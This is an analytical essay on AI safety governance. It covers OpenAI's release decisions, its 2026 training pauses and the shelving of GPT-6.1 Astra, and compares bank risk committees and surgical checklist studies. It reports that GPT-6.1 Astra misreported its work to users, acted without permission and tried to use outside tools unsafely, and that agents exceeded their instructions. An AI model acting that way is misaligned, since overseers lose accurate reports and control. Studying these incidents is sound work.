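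OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets the rules for ordinary release decisions. Under the April 2025 version, the company tests models for dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the results and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts or rejects the recommendations. The Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board may reverse them.

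*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) separates what this text requires from what it only permits, using a scale from the study of how objects shape behaviour. The strongest rules "demand" or "refuse" an action, and nobody can work around them. Weaker rules "request" or "encourage" an action, which pushes people towards it, or "allow" it, which leaves the choice open.

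They concluded that the framework contains no requirements. It includes requests to test for a few risks, which fall within only 3 of the 24 categories in the catalogue of AI risks they used for comparison. The chief executive may reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without the group. The text expressly denies the group the ability to "filibuster", so it cannot block him by stalling. He also appoints its members and controls the budget for the tests.

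Another clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its protection stronger than the rival's. Coggins and colleagues see this as permission to deploy more dangerous models. They understate how strict the conditions are, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

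The paper's strongest claim, that the framework guarantees nothing, rests partly on the framework being only a PDF file. That would be true of any voluntary policy, however strict, so it reveals little about OpenAI in particular. The paper also states that Altman co-leads the Safety and Security Committee, based on a May 2024 announcement that was out of date when the paper was written. Its reading of the sentence that the board "may reverse a decision" may be too generous to OpenAI, because it counts the sentence as a request to intervene when "may" only gives permission.

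Their description of who decides is more accurate. By default the chief executive decides, and everyone else either advises him or has to step in afterwards. The October 2025 agreements strengthened the committee's power to halt a release by putting it in a document that a court can enforce, but they did not require the committee to use it.

OpenAI says the framework is one part of a larger set of safety measures, and that carrying it out well requires "internal and external accountability". More recently, a spokesperson told Axios that the company had added safety requirements that could slow future releases, according to Business Today. Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly still fear that executives will put commercial interests first.

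### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in late summer 2026, after AI agents acted outside their limits during tests. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this form of training, a model improves by trial and reward. The pause covered training for models meant for customers. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

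In late September, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing more cases in which agents exceeded their instructions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself would decide when it had met that condition.

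OpenAI announced both pauses as its own decisions, and the evidence came from incidents. Neither pause had much immediate effect on deployment. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, days after the first pause ended. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI added two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its range in the same week as the second pause. A training pause delays models that do not exist yet, so its effect on releases would appear months later, and outsiders could not distinguish it from ordinary delays.

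### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October.

GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing demanding tasks without help, but it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might have been unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

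Jain also said that a model that keeps strictly within its permissions may give up too easily when it meets an obstacle, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this kind of "laziness". So the results were mixed, and somebody had to decide that the losses outweighed the gains. NPR reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. Neither NPR nor CBS News mentions the Safety and Security Committee, and both attribute the decision only to the company.

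Customers continued to use GPT-6 Astra instead of getting a more persistent model. OpenAI said other models would follow soon, so the loss may have been brief. The decision's effect on harm is unknown. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford also welcomed the decision and said outsiders need a way to find out how such decisions are made.

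### Outside assessors

OpenAI has taken a step towards outside scrutiny. In September Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which it said would also support its commitments under the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the organisations' tasks, and thezvi quotes the terms at length.

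| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring |
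| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, the tests and their results |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and correct training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, not defined further |

In some respects this goes well beyond what came before. Outside researchers who investigated an incident at OpenAI in July had six days on site. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text.

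Apollo's new terms give it more freedom. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, and it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo's terms don't show that METR's rights have improved since June. Transluce has less freedom and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings.

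Critics object that this falls well short of what Altman promised. Employees can talk to whomever they like, but OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and it often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

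Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also consider the terms a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. When Balesni asked colleagues why the company was negotiating at all, nobody had a good answer. The three may hold a grievance, but they had worked closely on the investigation of the July incident and knew how OpenAI dealt with outsiders.

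OpenAI replies that its rules balance deep access against security and confidentiality while protecting the assessors' independence, and that this is only a first phase. A year earlier, OpenAI had already argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments guard against blind spots. Thezvi criticizes the access but accepts that the four assessors are credible and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

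As thezvi points out, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For release decisions, this is the most important gap in their assignments. The assessors will examine models, training and tests, and OpenAI will still decide what to release.

### Did the tests stop the model, or a committee?

Some evidence suggests that tests stopped GPT-6.1 Astra and that committees had nothing to do with it, but it does not prove it. Jain's explanation was entirely about test results. The bodies with formal powers have a poor public record, since Microsoft bypassed the joint board and the nonprofit's board had to take Altman back. The Safety and Security Committee had held the power to halt releases for about two years, so that power alone cannot explain why OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026. The test results and the public alarm about AI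 agents were both new.

A test result stops a release only if someone with authority acts on it. With mixed results, a different decision-maker could have released the model with a warning. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or his delegate would normally make that decision, acting on the advisory group's recommendation. This is the most likely account of what happened, but it is inferred from the rules. The committee may have asked for the tests, set the standard for passing them or refused its approval without anyone announcing it.

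The committee could even have mattered without meeting. Suppose, for illustration, that executives value a release at 10 and that a veto would cost them 40 in embarrassment and wasted preparation. If they expect a veto with probability *q*, submitting the model is worthwhile only when

10 × (1 − *q*) > 40 × *q*

which means when *q* is below 20%. Executives who expected a 25% chance of a veto would drop the model themselves. The committee would have changed the outcome, and its minutes would contain no veto.

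Anticipation is easy to misuse as an explanation, because it can be used to credit a committee with decisions it never discussed. The announcement came a day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time when regulators and the public were watching the company closely. OpenAI's annual developer conference was also a day away, and the company has often presented new models there, so shelving this one had a downside. Any of these audiences could have made executives more cautious, with or without a committee.

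At most, the public evidence shows that the test results were the reason for shelving the model. It doesn't show whether OpenAI would have released the same model, with the same results, if the committee had not existed.

### Records that would answer the question

A few internal documents could settle much of this, provided that people wrote them at the time:

- The test results, with the dates on which the advisory group, the chief executive and the committee each received them. If the chief executive cancelled the launch before the committee saw anything, the committee did not order it.
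- The advisory group's recommendation and the chief executive's response. These would show whether he followed advice or overrode it, and a log covering several models would show how often he did each.
- The committee's agendas, papers and minutes. A request for more tests or a refusal of approval would be direct evidence of influence.
- Successive launch plans and the messages around them. If staff dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, they probably wrote so to each other.

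Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that auditors who report directly to the board examine such material. Their plan covers safety committees, the approval points before a release and the controls on overriding them. The auditors would need staff interviews and internal records as well as policies and organisation charts. Gomez and colleagues expect governance audits to cost less than model audits and to stay valid for longer, because decision rights change less often than models do. They found little evidence that existing outside checks on AI developers examine governance in this depth.

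California may obtain some of the records first. Its attorney general sued the nonprofit and the company on 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI signed with the assessors. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to do so (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit concerns unfair competition and public nuisance, not the 2025 agreement, so it could end without anyone examining how the committee handled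 a release.

Transluce may get closer with a second assessment, which it and OpenAI intend to carry out over about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results inform decisions to release models. But if the current limits on publication still apply, Transluce could not publish results about a model that never left the company, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

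## Risk committees and chief risk officers in American banks

Researchers have little to compare when they study one company's safety committee. American banks are a better test of decision rights because a law required many of them to create new oversight bodies within a few years, and their share prices provide a daily measure of risk.

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis. The Act required publicly traded bank holding companies (companies that own banks, called "banks" below) with at least $10 billion in assets to form a risk committee of the board. In its rules under the Act, the Federal Reserve added a requirement that banks with at least $50 billion appoint a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees how the bank manages risk (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*). Banks had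 until 2015 to comply. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for committees to $50 billion.

The committee had to be separate from the board's other committees, meet at least once a quarter, and have an independent chair and at least one expert in risk management. The risk officer had to report to both the chief executive and the committee. These requirements changed who reviews a bank's risk policies and who hears about problems, but did not forbid any loan or investment. The rules gave the committees less power than OpenAI's safety committee has, because managers still decide on particular loans and trades.

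### Comparing banks that had to change with banks that did not

The main study of these rules, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), uses difference-in-differences to compare two groups of banks above the size threshold. The treated banks had no risk committee when the Dodd-Frank Act became law and had to form one, while the control banks already had one. Both groups faced the rest of the Act, including stress tests and the Volcker rule on banks' own trading. Subtracting the control banks' change from the treated banks' change therefore removes the effect of those other rules, provided they affected both groups equally.

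Some treated banks took years to comply, so the researchers dropped the transition years. For a bank that formed its committee in 2012, the "before" period ends in 2010 and the "after" period starts in 2013. The 2019 version of the study had 14 treated banks and 38 controls for the committee, but only 4 treated banks and 19 controls for the risk officer.

The researchers also used a regression discontinuity around the $10 billion threshold, comparing banks that had to form a committee with smaller banks that had none. The sample covers the years after the Act and banks with assets between $3 billion and $17 billion. This design is weaker than a standard regression discontinuity because it leaves out banks on both sides of the threshold that had chosen to form a committee, so the remaining banks may differ in more than size. There were too few banks near $50 billion to do the same for risk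 officers.

*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the data as running from 2005 to 2018 and lists five measures of risk:

- Aggregate risk, the main measure, is the volatility of the bank's daily share returns.
- Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year.
- Expected default frequency is an estimate of how likely the bank is to default, based in the 2019 version on the coming year.
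- Derivative use shows how heavily the bank relies on contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.
- Non-performing loans are those that borrowers have stopped repaying as agreed.

The analysis has 120 versions, or specifications, each with a different combination of measure, method and oversight body. If neither committees nor risk officers had any effect, about 2.5% of specifications would still show a significant fall at the 5% level, and another 2.5% would show a significant rise.

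| Change in risk | Share of specifications | Approximate number | Number expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant fall | 3% | 4 | 3 |
| Significant rise | 14% | 17 | 3 |
| Neither | 83% | 99 | 114 |

Significant falls were about as common as chance alone would produce. Significant rises were much more common, but they are weaker evidence of harm than they seem because the specifications reuse the same banks and years, and measures such as volatility and tail risk usually move together. A few unusual banks could therefore produce many of the 17 rises.

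Risk officers may account for many of these rises. In the 2019 version, appointing one was associated with an increase in volatility equal to 23% of the median, while the committee had no significant effect. But the estimate for risk officers rests on four treated banks, too few for standard significance tests to be reliable. The evidence gives no sign that either requirement made banks safer, though it doesn't establish that risk officers made them riskier.

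### How much the null result rules out

The result for committees is moderately precise. The 2019 estimate for risk officers was an increase of 0.004 in daily volatility, significant at the 1% level, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.0015. If the committee estimate was about as precise, its 95% confidence interval would be roughly ±0.003, or 18% of the median. The study would probably have detected a one-third fall in volatility but could easily have missed a one-tenth fall.

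Volatility fell by about one standard deviation after 2010 in the banks that formed new committees. It fell even more in the banks that already had them, and the end of the financial crisis is the obvious explanation. Anyone who compared only the first group before and after the change could have mistakenly credited the new committees with the whole improvement.

The comparison with the control banks could understate the benefit of the new committees in two ways. First, the control banks' risk had risen more during the crisis, so it had further to fall. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues excluded 2008 and 2009, they still found no significant effect on volatility. Second, the other Dodd-Frank rules may have affected the control banks more, because banks that already had committees tended to be larger and more complex. If stress tests and trading limits reduced risk mainly at those banks,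 subtracting the control banks' change would make the new committees look less effective than they were.

### Volunteers and conscripts

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also examined banks that formed risk committees voluntarily. They followed banks above $10 billion from 2003 to 2018 and treated any committee formed before 2010 as voluntary and any later one as a response to the Act. This classification is rough, because some of the banks that formed a committee after 2010 might have done so without the law. By 2018, 54% of banks below the threshold had one.

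The banks that formed committees after the Act showed no significant change on any of eight measures of risk, loan losses and performance. Banks that formed them voluntarily had smaller losses on their worst days afterward, but also higher overall volatility, lower share returns and a lower return on equity. The paper's abstract describes the voluntary group as having lower risk, which is more favorable than the mixed results justify.

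Committees also seem to have been little help in the crisis. In 2006, 24 of the 61 banks above $10 billion had a risk committee. Stulz and colleagues found that these banks were no less risky and performed no better in 2007 and 2008 than the rest, after adjusting for characteristics such as size and capital.

Banks that chose to form risk committees differ from those required to form them in ways that matter for these comparisons. In 2006, the banks with risk committees were larger and more complex, and had thinner capital cushions. Standard accounts are a poor guide to the risks of a bank that trades derivatives, so its board has good reason to assign risk oversight to specialists. A bank that mostly lends to local businesses can rely on its audit committee. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023) suggests that the banks that would benefit from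 a committee may already have had one in 2010. If so, the Act added committees at the banks that needed them least, and the null result doesn't show that committees are useless at other banks.

Banks that formed committees voluntarily may also have done better because their boards wanted a committee and gave it real influence. Or a cautious board may both form a committee and reduce risk in other ways, in which case the effects of the board's caution would be wrongly attributed to the committee. If the voluntary adopters did better because they needed a committee, a regulator should require committees only at complex banks, but if they did better because their boards were committed to having one, a requirement will achieve little anywhere. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

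### Expertise and standing

Banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily had clearer benefits when more of its members had expertise in risk. Stulz and colleagues counted members as experts if they had served on another company's risk committee, had worked elsewhere as a finance chief or treasurer, or held an MBA or a master's degree in finance. Raising the share of experts from none to half the committee was associated with a fall in bad loans of 0.25 percentage points of assets, which is large compared with the 2006 average of 0.5% for banks with a committee. Banks with more experts on the committee also earned better returns for the risk they took.

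At banks that formed a committee after the Act, having more experts was instead associated with higher loan losses and higher profits, as one would expect if those banks were taking more risk. So expertise seems to help under some conditions but is not sufficient. An MBA is also weak evidence of expertise, and comparing many outcomes for several kinds of committee will produce some statistically significant results by chance.

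Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength and independence of a bank's risk management function with an index of six characteristics of the risk officer and the board committee that oversees risk. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk later.

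This does not contradict the null result on mandated committees, because a bank can satisfy the law with a weak committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested whether having a committee and a risk officer at all made a difference. Ellul and Yerramilli could compare only how strong these functions were, because they defined them so broadly that every bank in their sample had a committee throughout and a risk officer by 2008.

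The causal evidence for strong risk functions is weaker because no law required some banks, and not others, to strengthen theirs. An earlier version of the study, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for chief executives' pay incentives. Comparing each bank with itself accounts for lasting differences between banks, but a new chief executive who dislikes risk might strengthen the risk department and cut risky business in the same year.

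A risk officer with influence can also increase risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin studied why banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives soared after many of them appointed chief risk officers. They argue that these officers aimed to maximise returns for a given level of risk and favoured derivatives as a way to do so. According to a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell added that appointing a risk officer may have encouraged other managers to be less careful. The study covers derivatives, not total risk, and a bank might hire a risk officer because it already plans to expand in derivatives. Still, their argument is a plausible explanation for the increases in risk that Balasubramanyan and colleagues found after banks appointed risk officers.

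### What committees do with their time

Interviews with committee chairs suggest that the committees did substantive work. In 2017 one of Stulz's co-authors interviewed 19 chairs at listed financial firms, 14 of them at banks, for about two hours on average. The chairs usually dealt directly with the chief risk officer, by phone and in person, without needing to go through the chief executive. They described questioning managers, checking the bank's risk measures and giving advice. Among the chairs whose boards had formed the committee because of Dodd-Frank, none said they would return its work to the audit committee if the requirement ended.

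These chairs were describing their own performance, and the ones who agreed to talk may run better committees than average. In an earlier version of the paper, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) disclosed that one of them chairs a bank's board and two others do consulting work in the sector. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, the chairs rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7. Managers may have been anticipating objections, or the committees may have been easy to please.

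If the committees were working hard and risk did not fall, the problem may have been means–ends decoupling. The chairs reported spending 54% of meeting time on regulatory matters, such as preparing for inspections. Stulz and colleagues conclude that this leaves less time for monitoring, but the interviews don't show how much this matters. The researchers had two language models classify the transcripts. Among chairs with a clear answer, 38% had enough time for new issues according to one model's classifications, and 75% according to the other's.

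The banks in Balasubramanyan and colleagues' sample also wrote much more about risk. The word "risk" appeared an average of 170 times in a bank's annual filings in 2005 and 322 times in 2015. Banks that had to form committees did not increase their use of the word significantly more than the others, so even this change seems to have had another cause.

### An improvement in the accounts

The same requirement may have improved banks' financial reporting. Before the Act, many banks' audit committees were also responsible for risk. Chronopoulos, Rempoutsika and Wilson (2021), in *Audit Committee Oversight and Bank Financial Reporting Quality*, compared 23 banks that had to separate the two jobs with 22 that had already done so.

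The researchers measured loan loss provisions, the money a bank sets aside for loans it expects to go bad. Managers can set aside too much in one year and use the excess to raise reported profits later. The researchers used a statistical model to predict each bank's normal provisions and treated the gap between the predicted and actual figures as discretionary. At the banks that had to separate the committees, this gap shrank by 0.22% of total loans relative to the other banks, a large effect given that the average gap in the sample was 0.26%. They attribute this to the audit committee having more time for the accounts once another committee took over risk.

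The study's timing is a weakness because its "after" period starts in 2010, although banks had until 2015 to comply. The two groups also began to diverge in 2010, which either early compliance or the recovery from the crisis could explain. A placebo test that used 2008 as the date of the change found no effect. This gives the result some support, but it can't rule out the influence of other changes in 2010.

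It would make sense for the law to affect reporting and not risk. Reviewing the accounts is the audit committee's job, so extra time can improve them fairly directly. A bank's total risk also depends on its strategy, the economy and thousands of lending decisions. Research by Choi on rules about audit committees' expertise had a similar result, according to Purdue University. Banks with financial experts on the committee recognised loan losses sooner, especially if they also had good auditors and effective boards.

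The main study and the study of financial reporting both began with 52 banks above the threshold. In the main study, Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted 38 with a risk committee in mid-2010, while Chronopoulos and colleagues found only 22 with fully separate committees in 2009. Some banks may have formed a committee in between. But if some of the 38 still had to reorganise to comply, the rule also affected part of the main study's control group, which would push the estimated effect towards zero.

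### Whether lower risk is the right test

Stulz and colleagues argue that a good risk committee need not reduce risk. Banks make money by taking risks, and a board that trusts its risk measures may reasonably decide to take more. The researchers therefore prefer to use the Sharpe ratio, which divides a share's return above a safe interest rate by its volatility. Suppose a bank's shares return 6% above the safe rate with volatility of 30%, a ratio of 0.20. If better oversight raises that return to 9% and volatility to 36%, the ratio rises to 0.25. Shareholders earn more for each unit of risk, but a researcher who measured only volatility would conclude that the committee had failed.

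This is a good objection to judging committees by volatility alone, but it is a weak defense of the mandate. The banks that formed committees after the Act did not significantly improve their Sharpe ratios either. Congress also wanted a more stable financial system, and a bank whose shareholders earn high returns for extra risk can still fail and harm everyone else.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that the average could also conceal an effect if some banks discovered they were taking too much risk and others too little. If five banks cut their volatility by 10% and five raised it by 10%, the average would not change, even though all ten had responded to their committees. Even if this is true, requiring committees would be an unreliable way to reduce risk.

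### How far this applies to an AI developer's safety committee

The bank studies are a good reason not to treat having a committee as evidence of safety. This applies to the board committees in the White House accord and to ratings that credit developers for having a committee. A developer that forms one only because someone requires it resembles the banks that showed no reduction in risk.

However, the null result could understate what a safety committee can do, since the bank committees had less power than OpenAI's. The leading AI developers also resemble the complex banks that chose to have committees more than the simpler banks that formed them only when required to. The developers' risks are new, and ordinary financial accounts contain little information about them, so specialists on the board should be more useful there than at the simpler banks.

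Unlike AI developers, banks had established measures of credit and market risk for their committees to use, and regulators who reviewed the minutes of committee meetings. If required committees had little measurable effect on risk even under close supervision, there is no strong reason to expect more from a committee like OpenAI's, which outsiders rarely observe.

Share prices would be a poor measure of an AI developer's safety, since people outside the company would bear much of the harm from a dangerous model. The direct equivalent of a bank's tail risk would be the chance of a rare disaster, which nobody can estimate from a few years of releases. Researchers would have to rely on intermediate outcomes such as release delays, which are a less direct measure of harm.

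The conditions associated with better results at banks, including relevant expertise and a strong, independent risk function, are easier to check. The chair of OpenAI's committee is a computer scientist but may not have expertise in biological weapons or cyberattacks. AI companies could easily copy the banks' practice of letting chairs phone the chief risk officer directly.

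## Surgical safety checklists: one procedure, different results

The bank studies could show that a committee existed, but not how much work went into making it effective. Surgical checklists are better suited to that question because hospitals in many countries adopted much the same procedure, some with training and long-term support and others mainly because a government told them to. The main outcome, patient deaths, is also easier to interpret than the volatility of a bank's shares.

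The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a checklist of 19 items for use in any operating room. The surgical team confirms the items aloud at three points:

- Before the anaesthetic, staff check the patient's identity, consent and allergies, the planned operation and the marked site, and prepare for breathing problems and heavy bleeding.
- Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes the critical steps, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
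- Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no instruments or sponges are missing and that any specimen has the right label, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

A rule that hospitals must complete the checklist and report how often they do so is close to a documentation duty. It does not change how surgeons operate or require new equipment in most hospitals. But staff who follow the checklist also talk to each other more and may give antibiotics at a better time, so the rule does more than add documentation.

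### The eight-hospital study

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports results from hospitals in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, Amman, New Delhi, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. It covers 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

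Governments acted quickly on these results. According to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, a safety alert required every hospital in England and Wales to adopt the checklist by February 2010.

The study had no comparison group because Haynes and colleagues thought that randomly assigning the checklist to some operating rooms would influence practice in the others. They argue that death rates do not normally fall this much within a year, which is a good reason to doubt that an existing trend explains the whole improvement, though it could explain some of it. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a later study of about 20,000 patients in Auckland, one of the eight sites. Outcomes there improved from 2004 to 2013, both before and after the hospital adopted the checklist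 in 2007. Deaths within 90 days went from 4% to 3%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Staff may also have been more careful because they were taking part in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer's presence in the operating room did not explain the improvement, but teams without an observer presumably knew about the study too.

It is also unclear which parts of the checklist helped. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Correct use of antibiotics rose from 56% to 83%, which should have prevented some infections. However, one of the three hospitals with a statistically significant fall in complications carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after it introduced the checklist. Its improvement must have had another cause, such as the new team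 briefings, extra attention from researchers or chance.

The evidence on deaths was weaker for hospitals in rich countries. At the four in the study, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6% (from about 18 deaths to 11), but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Ontario's null result

The Canadian province of Ontario provided a much larger test. From July 2010, its health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. For *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) asked hospitals when they had introduced their checklists. They then compared two three-month periods, one ending three months before that date and one starting three months after it.

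The 101 hospitals in the analysis performed 109,341 procedures in the earlier period and 106,370 in the later one. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths in hospital or within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). Because deaths were rare, this is almost the same as the later death rate divided by the earlier one, so the data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the death rate to a 3% rise. At the original rate, about 755 patients would have died in the later three-month period. The best estimate is just under 70 fewer deaths with the checklist than without it, but there could have been about 150 fewer or about 20 more.

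This null result rules out a near-halving of deaths like the one in the eight-hospital study, but not a smaller benefit that would still be well worth having. Judging by the width of the interval, the study with the null result had about an 80% chance of detecting a one-sixth fall in deaths and would probably have missed a one-tenth fall.

Bryce Taylor and three colleagues criticise the Ontario study in *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!*, published by Longwoods. One of the study's analyses gave a p-value of 0.07, from which they conclude with "93% confidence" that 70 people died because hospitals were not using the checklist. This misreads the p-value, which is not the probability that the checklist has no effect. Two of the four had led Toronto's part of the WHO study, and the other two worked for the Scottish Government, whose checklist programme they praise.

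They also suggest that the many low-risk operations in the data hid a benefit for sicker patients, but the study's subgroup results give this little support. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital and from 4.51% to 4.12% in emergency surgery. These relative falls of 8% and 9% are about the same as for all patients. The low baseline risk did make the estimate less precise.

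Among individual complications, unplanned returns to the operating room fell from 1.94% to 1.78%, while blood clots in deep veins rose from 0.03% to 0.07%. Both changes were statistically significant, but the complication data came from administrative records, which are less reliable than the checks by trained staff in the eight-hospital study. Better recording could explain some of the increase in clots.

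### Scotland's fall in deaths

Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national patient safety programme. *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved surgery between 2000 and 2014. The death rate was almost flat before 2008, fell by about 0.07 percentage points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and fell more slowly afterwards. About two-thirds of the total decline came between 2008 and 2010.

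Ramsay and colleagues report a relative reduction of 36.6%, which comes from comparing the 2014 death rate with a projection. The rate in 2014 was 0.46%, and it would have been 0.72% if the trend before 2008 had continued:

(0.72 − 0.46) ÷ 0.72 ≈ 36%

The small difference from 36.6% is due to rounding. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 55%. This method, called an interrupted time series, allows for a trend already under way, which Ontario's comparison of two periods did not. But it cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that began to reduce surgical deaths around 2008.

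For comparison, Ramsay and colleagues examined 5.8 million admissions without surgery and found no improvement in the death rate, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely explanation. Better anaesthesia or safer surgical techniques could still explain the result, because they would help only patients who had operations. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause, and they did not measure how well teams used the checklist.

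Ontario's death rate fell about as fast as Scotland's did while the checklist was being introduced there. The midpoints of Ontario's two study periods were nine months apart, and the death rate fell by 0.06 points between them. At Scotland's rate of decline, it would have fallen by about 0.05 points in nine months. This does not show that Ontario was following the same trend, because the two studies defined deaths differently and covered different mixes of operations, and Ontario's fall could be due to chance. But it suggests that a study with Ontario's design could easily have missed an effect like Scotland's.

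Taylor and colleagues therefore reasonably argue that the Ontario study measured outcomes too early, but Urbach and colleagues also tried longer and shorter intervals and found similar results.

### South Carolina's volunteers

South Carolina is the only one of these cases with a comparison group of surgical patients at other hospitals. Every hospital in the state that performed surgery could choose to join the programme. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2018), report that 14 hospitals completed it, accounting for nearly 40% of the state's surgery. Their death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. At the other 44 hospitals, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%, according to Mathias (2017). These rates are much higher than Ontario's, largely because they exclude day surgery.

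The difference-in-differences estimate, in percentage points, is:

effect = (2.84 − 3.38) − (3.71 − 3.50) = −0.54 − 0.21 = −0.75

That is 22% of the starting rate, which matches the reduction Mathias reports. More than a quarter of the reduction comes from a rise in the other hospitals' death rate that was not statistically significant. If their rate had stayed at 3.50%, the estimated reduction would have been 16%.

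Becker's Hospital Review reports that death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, which makes the comparison more credible. Self-selection is still a serious problem, as it was with the banks that formed risk committees voluntarily. The 14 hospitals chose to join and then finished a demanding programme, and any that dropped out went into the comparison group.

Some of the 44 other hospitals may also have been using a checklist, so the estimate is better evidence about the whole programme than about the checklist itself.

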